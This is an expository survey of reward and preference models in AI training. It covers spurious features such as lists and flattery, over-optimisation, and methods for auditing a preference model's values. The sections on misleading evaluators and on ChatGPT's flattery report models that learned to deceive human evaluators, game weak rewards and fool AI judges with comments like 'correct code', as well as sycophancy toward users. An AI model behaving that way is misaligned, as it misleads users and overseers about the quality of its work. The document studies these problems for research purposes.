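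Stated preferences are only useful if the model can recognise them in code. In Mokhova and colleagues' test of models' stated and actual choices, Qwen3-8B appeared consistent 90% of the time. But when the researchers swapped the order of the options, it never chose the same option, so it had been choosing by position. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and the test didn't measure how well models follow a user's stated preference. Even so, developers should check for position bias before they rely on a settings menu.

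Knowing who the user is also doesn't reveal what the code is for. If a developer chose short scripts one evening because they were rushed, a personal profile built from those choices would favor short scripts on the next job too, when the same developer might want every safeguard.

Personal scores can also change the preferences they are supposed to measure. *Constructive Alignment* argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems, so satisfying those preferences doesn't prove that a system respects its users. For example, a developer could accept more of a tool's heavily commented code each month because the tool has learned what the developer likes or because the developer has got used to the tool, and the acceptance rate would look the same in both cases.

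A shared standard is easier to inspect and test, and it can protect people other than the user, whereas with a personal score the letting agent would get exactly the script they want. But a shared standard may suit whoever set it, or the majority, and leave the forty developers who need full comments without them.

Whether to use a personal score or a shared standard can depend on the criterion. How much an assistant explains in a chat window mainly affects the person reading, so a personal score suits it. Security should follow a shared standard, because the people whose data leaks are usually not the people who chose the code. Comments fall in between, since they stay in the file for whoever changes it next. Two developers working on the same file can't each have their own version, so a project standard makes more sense than a personal one.

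## Unintended features of the score, and what training does with them

Unlike a rubric, a fitted score rewards some features that nobody chose, because they often appear in the outputs that annotators preferred. When developers train a policy to raise the score, the policy produces more of these features and sometimes less of what the annotators wanted.

### How an accidental feature earns points

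Thorough answers often contain lists, so an annotator who picks the more thorough answer will often pick one with a list, even if they don't care about lists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection. When only one answer in a pair had a list, the answer with the list won 65.5% of the time.

If a preference model could detect only lists, the Bradley-Terry formula would make a list worth log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points. A real preference model detects much more, but it still gives lists some of those points if few training pairs compare thorough prose with a list that has little content.

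Even a slight imbalance can matter. An answer with technical jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.18 points. If two answers are otherwise equal, that lead predicts that people will choose the one with jargon only slightly more often, but a program that picks the higher-scoring answer will choose it every time. Reinforcement learning also pushes the policy towards whatever scores higher, however narrow the lead.

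### Changing one feature at a time

A preference for long answers may be a preference for the information in them rather than for length itself. To separate the two, Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers that were meant to differ in only one feature. They studied length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery, which here includes agreeing too readily with the user. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions so that any general effect of rewriting applied to both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority view counted.

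Four preference models trained on Skywork pairs disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They did worse than guessing on jargon and vagueness. Overall, people slightly disliked the added features (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choices), while the models tended to choose responses with them (+0.36). The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices, which understates the difference because the two correlations have opposite signs.

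The preference models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, so the models and people seldom disagreed. The models also chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but they disagreed with people on about 41% of the pairs. Three AI judges, including GPT-4o, chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

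The rewriting didn't always isolate the feature. In the paper's example for length, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions a stress hormone. A reader could prefer it for the extra facts rather than its length. The results also record only which version scored higher, so a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 3.

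### Names and comments in code

Code has surface features of its own. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five programming languages, each with one correct and one wrong solution. They removed the comments, altered the programs in six ways that didn't affect their behavior, and asked AI judges whether each program was correct. The table shows the percentage of Python programs that two of the judges accepted.

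| Change to the program | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Llama-3.1-70B, correct programs | Llama-3.1-70B, wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 49.0 | 16.5 |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 92.2 | 49.0 | 83.3 | 41.9 |
| A comment claiming an expert author | 84.6 | 39.2 | 46.2 | 16.5 |
| A comment admitting inexperience | 79.6 | 29.0 | 49.5 | 15.1 |
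| Comments describing a different task | 60.5 | 17.5 | 24.5 | 7.0 |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 87.3 | 44.6 | 50.0 | 18.1 |
| One unused function | 77.7 | 32.8 | 44.4 | 17.2 |

With the comment "correct code", Llama accepted far more programs, both correct and incorrect. Its overall accuracy rose from 66% to 71% because it had been too strict before. The comment mostly made Llama more lenient and had little effect on its ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. If every program had the same comment, their ranking might hardly change. The comment is dangerous when only some programs have it, and a policy in training can learn to add it.

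The comments describing a different task are a less clear case. Moon and colleagues asked only whether the program worked, so a judge that rejected a working program made a mistake. But a human reviewer would also object to a comment that misdescribes the code.

In further tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged Python programs more favourably as the random variable names got longer, and even two random letters led to more favourable judgements than the programmers' own names. Adding eight unused functions raised its acceptance of wrong programs from 37% to 53%. Asking it to write test cases before deciding roughly halved the average effect of the six changes on wrong programs, but barely reduced the effect on correct ones. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

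Mokhova and colleagues saw something similar when they read gpt-5-mini's reasons for choosing between faster and slower programs. The model sometimes picked the slower program because it looked simpler, or took into account comments and the use of a particular library. They read only 20 cases, and at least one expert had disagreed with the model in each, so this doesn't show how common the problem is.

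The judges that Moon and colleagues tested are old, and they graded programs one at a time. Testing a judge on preference pairs requires a slightly different design, in which only one of the two programs has the misleading feature. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) uses this design, for example by attaching a confident explanation with a subtle logical flaw to one program without changing its code. This matters for coding assistants because they usually explain the code they write.

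### What happens as training gets harder

A slight preference for lists does little harm when a program uses the score once, to choose between two ordinary answers. It can do more harm in training, which searches for whatever scores highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes during that search. Human judgements were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter preference model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller preference models on its labels. They could then optimise against a small model's score and check the gold score at any point.

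They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the small preference model picks its favourite. If d is the square root of the drift from the starting model, the gold score follows

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

Roughly, a measures how fast quality improves and b how fast the improvement wears off. For example, if a = 0.5 and b = 0.125 in best-of-n, picking the best of about 150 answers gives a drift of 4, so d is 2 and the gold score peaks at 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5. Picking the best of about 22,000 answers gives a drift of 9, so d is 3 and the gold score falls to 0.375, although the small model rates the chosen answer higher. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results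 for up to 60,000.

In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for preference models of every size and only b changed, so a larger preference model mainly delays the decline. More data also helped, but preference models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought an improvement, but training four times on the same ones did not. A larger policy gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same drift.

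Penalizing policies for drifting from the starting model did not improve their gold scores at any given amount of drift. The penalty only limited how far they drifted, which a developer could also do by ending training sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Any imperfect score will somewhat overstate the quality of the answers it ranks highest. Suppose a score is true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 4 points above average will then, on average, be only 2 points above average in quality, because the highest-scoring answers tend to have errors that raised their scores. Errors like these shrink the gains but can't make quality fall as the score rises, and in the experiments quality did fall. Accidental features would explain this. In the training pairs, a list usually comes with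 a thorough answer, but a policy can learn to write the list without being thorough.

The gold model is also a preference model and may have shared weaknesses with the small ones, but OpenAI's earlier experiment with Reddit summaries found the same rise and fall using human annotators. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also holds for methods such as direct preference optimisation, so doing without a separate preference model doesn't avoid the problem. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers.

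Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the drift, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality among outputs, and p is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the drift and the logarithm limits the gain. If p is 1, the gain is at most 3.9 times σ with 1,000 comparisons and 4.9 times σ with 100,000, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by only about a quarter. The formula also suggests how far to train, since drifting much beyond the logarithm risks over-optimisation without any further gain.

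The proof assumes that the quality of one output gives no information about the quality of another, but real preference models are useful because they generalise. The limit may therefore be too low in practice. Still, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

Paul and colleagues note that checking a preference model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can miss over-optimisation. The pairs usually come from models not trained against that score, so they contain few of the outputs that exploit it.

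### When people can't see the decline

The gold model in these experiments always registered the fall in quality, but people may not. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether people notice in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and access to the passage. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on their own tests.

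For the reading task, the researchers trained the model against two preference models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on votes from a public site for comparing chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a preference model. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This crude rule matched a person's verdicts almost as well as another person did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

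The share of correct outputs barely changed with training. The table shows how the evaluators' judgements changed. Its last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Reading, trained on judgements of arguments | Reading, trained on chatbot votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
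| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first column, evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained, even though they worked at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

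The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. The reward did not depend on readability, and evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which these programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program failed nearly three quarters of the full test suite but passed every test the evaluator tried. The original model's program did much better on the full suite but failed the evaluator's first test.

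When Wen and colleagues trained on the full set of tests instead, correctness improved and evaluators were misled much less. This suggests that the weak reward was the cause, not reinforcement learning in general. The programming experiment is also close to the gaming of unit tests, since its reward consisted of two unit tests. It had only ten evaluators, and the models were small and are now very old. The reading experiment is better evidence about preference models, because both of its scores came from real human judgements.

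### ChatGPT's week of flattery

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

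The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It hasn't published how it weighted the rewards, but a small change in weighting can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main score is 0.5 points higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, and the ratings score is 0.8 points lower. If the ratings count half as much as the main score, the frank answer scores 0.1 points higher overall. If they count 70% as much, the flattering answer scores 0.06 points higher.

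OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the numbers look good.

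OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how far an accidental feature can spread. It explains why OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward used to train it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. This preference appeared in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of its mentions of goblins.

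OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins also became more common without that personality. Some of the model's own answers had gone into later training data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. When employees tried that model in Codex, the company's coding tool, it also mentioned goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

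### What the remedies achieve

Length is the easiest unintended feature to measure, so a natural remedy is to subtract a length penalty from the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a length correction during training. The correction changed how often the policy's answers won at a given drift, but it didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A correction can also penalise useful content, such as the backup and the confirmation step in the sixty-line script for deleting duplicate customers.

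To correct the training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and trained their preference models further on the results. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but only 3 for length. It rose for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. The method works well against features that people dislike, but someone has to think of those features in advance.

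Another approach is to train several preference models and combine their scores, either by averaging them or by taking the lowest. An output that exploits one model's quirk should then score badly with the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this with a gold model in place of people and found that it helped. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) calls the improvements limited. Combining scores can't remove a bias that all the models share. If they all learned from pairs in which lists usually won, even the lowest score will probably favour lists.

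Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because they let the preference model be trained on what the policy has started to do. Wolf and colleagues ran the training loop four times, collecting new comparisons each time, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation fell with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked far better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each round from the original policy was also safer, since a policy that had gone wrong early often failed to recover.

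These experiments used tiny models, with a policy of 410 million parameters, but the larger uncertainty is whether human labels would work as well as the gold model's. The gold model applied the same standard in every round, however well the policy had learned to exploit the preference model. Human annotators might be less reliable by the fourth round than in the first. If the policy has learned to write incorrect programs that pass the annotators' tests, as in Wen and colleagues' study, new labels will reward those programs again. New labels help most when annotators have the time or tools to check what they are judging.

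### Fault or taste?

Bharadwaj and colleagues treated the preference models' higher scores for lists as a bias, but the people they asked mostly preferred lists too. Training the models to score lists lower therefore made them worse at predicting those people's choices. A developer might still want fewer lists, perhaps because they can hide weak reasoning, but that preference would be the developer's own value, and it would be misleading to call acting on it correcting an error.

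A score is plainly flawed when it rewards a feature that people don't want once they see it without the qualities it usually accompanies. Vagueness mostly fits this description, as do most of the tricks in Moon and colleagues' tests. Nobody wants eight functions that the program never calls, and readers learn nothing from the words "correct code".

Length is harder to classify. Repetition is a fault in almost any answer, but readers differ in how much background and commenting they need. A preference model that favours longer versions therefore serves some readers better and others worse. A length correction does the reverse, so developers who apply one should say which readers they have in mind.

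The score can correctly predict that people will choose flattery and still be a bad guide for training. Users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the April update to GPT‑4o, but the company withdrew it anyway. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a value judgement about which of a user's preferences should count, and in this case a sound one. Someone who asks whether a business plan will work needs to know if it won't, even if they would give praise a thumbs-up.

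But a developer could use the same reasoning to excuse overriding any preference they dislike, and some people have good reasons to want encouragement. A beginner sharing their first program may learn more from praise and one correction than from a list of twelve faults. OpenAI acknowledged that a single default "can't capture every preference" and said it would let users choose from several personalities.

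## Ways to find out which values a preference model holds

OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before its April 2025 update, so it learned about the problem from users. Researchers can look for such leanings earlier by studying the comparisons a preference model learned from, giving it questions or pairs of outputs designed to reveal a leaning, or inspecting the numbers inside it. Here, a value means a consistent tendency to score one kind of output above another when either would do the job, which is different from the way a person holds values.

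### Measuring a list of features

A simple audit starts with a list of features and measures how much each one raises the score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with Anthropic's public dataset of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, which has 160,800 pairs. Their list had 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the two that the data should teach, and the other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were ones that a preference model might pick up by accident. GPT-4 Turbo marked which features each text had, and the researchers then fitted a formula to the scores:

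score = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + …

Each f is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α allows for differences between requests. The researchers call β the "feature imprint", an estimate of how many points a feature adds when the other features stay the same.

One version of a small public preference model was trained without the Anthropic data and another with it. With the data, the imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 2.09 points means an 89% chance of being preferred, so the training seems to have had the intended effect.

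Even so, the second version scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs. It is hard to tell whether the preference model or the annotators were wrong. GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the annotators in 86% of the pairs that both versions got right, but in only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong. Some annotators may have chosen carelessly, or GPT-4 Turbo and the preference model may share a standard that the annotators didn't use. Many pairs also offered little basis for choosing, since GPT-4 Turbo's labels showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of them.

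This method can only find what is on the list, and it relies on an AI model's labels. Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different model assigned them. They also report 66% disagreement with human choices on OpenAI's summary comparisons, which were part of the first version's training data. That would be much worse than guessing, so the figure is more likely the rate of agreement.

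### Finding features nobody listed

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, let the data suggest the features. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild each difference from a few of 32 possible features, using about four per pair.
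3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, have it describe the feature in words, and check the description on 300 other pairs.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, allowing for length.

The first three steps show what a preference model could learn from a dataset, without using the annotators' choices. This depends on how the answers in each pair differ. In the PRISM dataset, the answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to write four answers with different values, and the answers differed more in content, such as luxury or budget travel.

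The fourth step shows which answers people chose. In votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were for toxic content. In Anthropic's data, helping with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. Jokes raised the win rate on Reddit but lowered it in Anthropic's data. Developers often mix such datasets, so a preference model's scores may depend on how many pairs come from each one.

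A feature's effect can be misleading unless you read the response pairs behind it. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. A preference model trained on these pairs might still learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

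The team also used the method to change a preference model's values. They reversed the labels on 1,000 LMArena pairs in which voters had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other abilities hardly changed. This replaced the voters' judgement with the researchers' own, though anyone can see which labels they changed.

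The features achieved about two thirds of an ordinary preference model's improvement over guessing. The rest may include things people cared about that 32 short descriptions can't express. The researchers removed coding and maths questions because those choices may depend on correctness, which the lists of numbers they used probably don't represent. The method might still work for visible choices in code, such as which library a program uses.

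*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which can also expose annotators' biases. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically reliable preferences.

### Training with and without a pair

Neither method shows which patterns a preference model has learned as general rules and which it has memorised. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) tested this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* by training the same preference model 25 times on different parts of a dataset. Each pair was in the training data 20 times and left out five times. If the model gives the recorded choice an average probability of 90% in the runs that included the pair and 55% in the runs that didn't, the pair's memorisation score is the difference, 0.35.

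They applied the method to PRISM and Community Alignment, and found that the pairs the models memorised were mostly ones in which people had strongly preferred one answer. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, because a good preference model should recognise easy cases without having seen them. For PRISM, the training formula used the strength of each preference, which partly explains the result. The formula for Community Alignment did not use preference strength, but the pattern was similar.

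In PRISM, memorisation depended most on which language model had written each answer. The preference models had learned to favour the style of popular models, so they did badly on new pairs in which a usually unpopular model had written the better answer. In Community Alignment, the preference models did much worse on new pairs from people with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these people's English or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment round, which aimed to include more people with less education. The preference models may therefore have been responding to how the organisers recruited people as well as to what those people wanted.

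The main experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters. A smaller repeat with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Survey questions

Auditors can also test a finished preference model without seeing its training data. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven public preference models 493 questions from surveys of Americans. Each model scored every possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into percentages using the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to several options.

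Elle compared these percentages with the answers of 60 groups, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and politics. The preference models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. Groups with more extreme political views were among the worst matched.

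The models may not favour Southern opinions, because the percentages also depend on how widely a model spreads its scores. Scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 for three answers give 37%, 33% and 30%. Multiplying the scores by ten keeps the order the same but gives 67%, 24% and 9%. A preference model with closely bunched scores will therefore best match groups whose members are evenly divided, whatever their opinions. Comparing only the top-scoring answers would help rule out this effect.

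Elle also tried to steer the models by describing a person from a particular group in the prompt. This had little effect, and most models matched the groups better without the description. Themis responds when the prompt names a criterion, but it was trained on such prompts. Most of the survey results date from late 2024 and come from older models, so they are weak evidence of whether newer ones can be steered.

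### Pairs that differ in one social detail

Survey questions are a direct way to find out a model's opinions. A less obvious test is to have the model compare two sentences that differ in a social detail. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models this way and studied five closely. In one test, each model chose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a short text. The table shows the results for Skywork-8B, a widely used preference model, converted from log-odds to percentages.

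| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite leanings cancel out. Of the 16 dedicated preference models in the study, 12 reliably favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the opposite.

A second test of gender bias, which used sentences about people at work that differed only in the pronoun, gave different results. ArmoRM, another of the five models, showed almost no preference for "he" or "she" in this test, but chose the stereotype in 67% of the gender pairs in the first. The tests measure different things, since a model can treat the two pronouns equally overall and still favor the stereotype that nurses are women.

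The wording of the prompt also affects the results, so an auditor who tries only one wording could easily mistake confusion about the task for a value. InternLM2-7B chose an irrelevant sentence over a stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, which looked like a strong aversion to stereotypes. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, it did so in only about 13%. On a set of short moral questions, changing the prompt raised another model's accuracy from 39% to nearly 100%.

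Models that ranked highly on the RewardBench leaderboard were better at recognising safe and moral answers, but no less biased about gender. They avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, though Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the family of the base model predicted this better than the ranking did.

### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to translate RewardBench's requests and answers into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, while trying to keep their meaning. After translation, the 17 models they tested picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically reliable for 12 of them. When the request was for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model favoured a refusal in the original English but an answer that gave a PIN in the translated version.

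All 17 models also scored the original answers above their translations. The translation rules may have caused some of this, since people had rated such translations as only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no reliable difference. The evidence that the models score translated text less accurately is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that they penalize the dialect itself is much weaker.

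The models also gave higher scores to mainstream English answers when the request was in African American Language. Whether this is a fault depends on what speakers of that language want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used African American Language as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Asking speakers what they want would do more to settle this than scoring more answers.

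### Inspecting named components

Some preference models have named scores, but an auditor still needs to check what each score measures. ArmoRM gives each answer 19 separate scores and combines them with weights that depend on the request. Five of the scores concern code: complexity, style, explanation, following instructions and readability. GPT-3.5 graded much the same qualities in CodeUltraFeedback, where top marks for readability required comprehensive comments. ArmoRM's readability score may therefore measure how heavily a program is commented.

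To check whether a component measures the quality it is named for, an auditor needs pairs that differ in that quality and little else. Suppose people choose a program because it works, although its code is messier than the alternative. An accurate readability score will rank the alternative higher, and an auditor who uses everyday preferences will wrongly conclude that the component is broken. Conversely, if the better programs in a dataset also tend to be tidier, a component that responds only to correctness will look like a good measure of readability.

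Most preference models have no named components, so Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, examined the list of numbers from which a preference model computes its score. They kept the model fixed and trained a simple classifier on these numbers to predict six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The best model's average accuracy was 79.6% with two levels per quality and 67.0% with three, although guessing is also less accurate with three levels.

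Some of these results are weaker evidence than they seem. Five different models got exactly 90.9% for complexity, which would happen if 90.9% of the test answers had the same label and the classifiers always chose it. A successful classifier also shows only that the information is available. The last layer may give it no weight, so a model could represent whether a program has comments without that affecting its score.

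*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applies sparse autoencoders to the inner layers of a preference model with 7 billion parameters to identify the features most responsible for raising or lowering its scores. The researchers then used some of these features to write a "jailbreak" answer by hand. This is a stronger test than labeling a feature, because it checks whether adding the feature changes the score. The exhaustive token search that revealed "freedom" and "love" does not examine the model's inner layers.

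### What to look for in code

None of these audits was designed for code, and two deliberately removed it. But values in code often appear as defaults, which are easy to vary one at a time.

The choice of tools is one example. Lukas Twist and colleagues at King's College London reported in 2025 that language models most often chose Python for high-performance projects to which it was poorly suited, and never chose Rust, which is faster. In the same year, Xiaoyu Zhang and colleagues reported that models favoured services from certain companies, including Google and Amazon, and sometimes replaced the service in a user's code without being asked. Both studies examined language models' outputs, and neither traced these habits to a preference model. Popular tools appear in far more of the text that language models learn from, which could explain much of this behaviour.

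To find out whether a preference model adds to the habit of favouring one supplier, an auditor could take one working program and write equivalent versions for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The preference model would then score each version as a response to a request that names no company. If one version consistently scored higher, even after the auditor matched length and style, training a model to raise that score would push customers towards that version's supplier.

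Paul and colleagues tested preference models directly on security, and the strong general models usually scored the safer program higher. This doesn't show how heavily a model weighs safety against convenience. A better test would compare the scores of a short script that skips the check on a website's identity and a longer one that keeps the check and explains how to fix a failure. The auditor could then shorten the safe script step by step to see at what length it starts to score higher than the unsafe one.

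None of the audits described here covers accessibility, which would need a similar test. An auditor could remove the hidden label that lets a screen reader identify the date field in a booking form. Both versions would look the same in a screenshot, so a preference model that learned from people's votes on appearance might score them equally. Accessibility features could even lower the score if annotators had mostly seen them where they were irrelevant, as sustainability did in Community Alignment.

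A preference model may also favour one human language in names and comments. Mire and colleagues removed code because translating a programming language's keywords could break a program, but comments and most variable names can be translated safely. For a request in Spanish, an auditor could compare the model's scores for the same program with Spanish and English comments. A school in Bogotá would probably want Spanish, while an international project might require English, so a model that always favoured English would apply one group's convention to everyone.

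### What to look for in summaries

Summaries have to leave things out, so an auditor can test a preference model's values by comparing how it scores summaries that keep different points. Suppose a council closes a library to save £200,000, and residents object that children will have nowhere to study after school. The auditor could write two summaries of equal length, one giving only the council's reason and the other only the residents' objection, and have the model score both. If the official reason usually scored higher across many such disputes, the model would favour institutions over the people they affect. The auditor should report the results by topic, because in an overall average, a lean towards the council on libraries could cancel out a lean towards tenants on housing.

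Omissions from a summary can have serious consequences. In 2025, Sam Rickman at the London School of Economics published a test based on the care records of 617 older people. He changed the person's gender in each record and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A care worker who relied on Gemma's summaries might underestimate women's needs.

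This evidence is again about finished language models, so the difference could have come from their initial training text, imitation of human answers or a preference model. To test the preference model separately, an auditor could write one summary that stresses a person's needs and another that stresses their independence, then score both for Mr Smith and for Mrs Smith. If the first summary scores 0.8 points higher than the second for him but only 0.3 points higher for her, the preference model favours stressing the same needs more strongly when the person is a man. Comparing the two gaps removes any general preference for one summary or one name.

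The training pairs are also worth checking. If both summaries in every pair report the council's reason and omit the objection, annotators can't indicate whose argument they think a summary should include. The first three steps of Movva and colleagues' method could reveal this gap before anyone pays for labels.

### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders can run these tests only on preference models they have access to, and companies seldom release the ones behind their commercial products. The audits described here used public models. A company could keep its model private and still let approved auditors submit pairs and see the scores. Limiting the number of requests would make it harder to learn how to exploit the scores.

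Scores show what a preference model favours but not whether the developer intended it, so auditors also need the instructions that annotators or AI judges followed. Suppose a model scores heavily commented code higher. If the instructions called for heavy commenting, the developer made a choice that others can dispute. If they called for brief comments, something went wrong in the labelling or the fitting. Auditors could find out which by relabelling a sample of the training pairs under the same instructions.

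Details about annotators made some of the most useful findings possible. Verhoeven and colleagues could spot the effect of the second recruitment round only because the dataset's creators had published who took part and when. Even anonymous identification numbers help. Movva and colleagues used them to estimate that 18% of the Community Alignment annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, although lists won overall. For code, a developer could also record each annotator's years of experience, main programming language, and whether they maintain software or mostly write new programs. Enough such details could identify someone, and PRISM has 77 pieces of information about each participant. With broad categories, an auditor could still answer most questions at less risk to privacy.

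Naming the base model would let others train on the same pairs from a different base, as Christian and colleagues did. It would also show when agreement between preference models means little because they share a base. Three of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely have Llama bases, and the developers of one trained it on data derived from another's. The name isn't always enough, though. Revel and colleagues suspected that some of the disagreement with annotators came from what the base model had learned, but they couldn't check because they had no access to its original training data.

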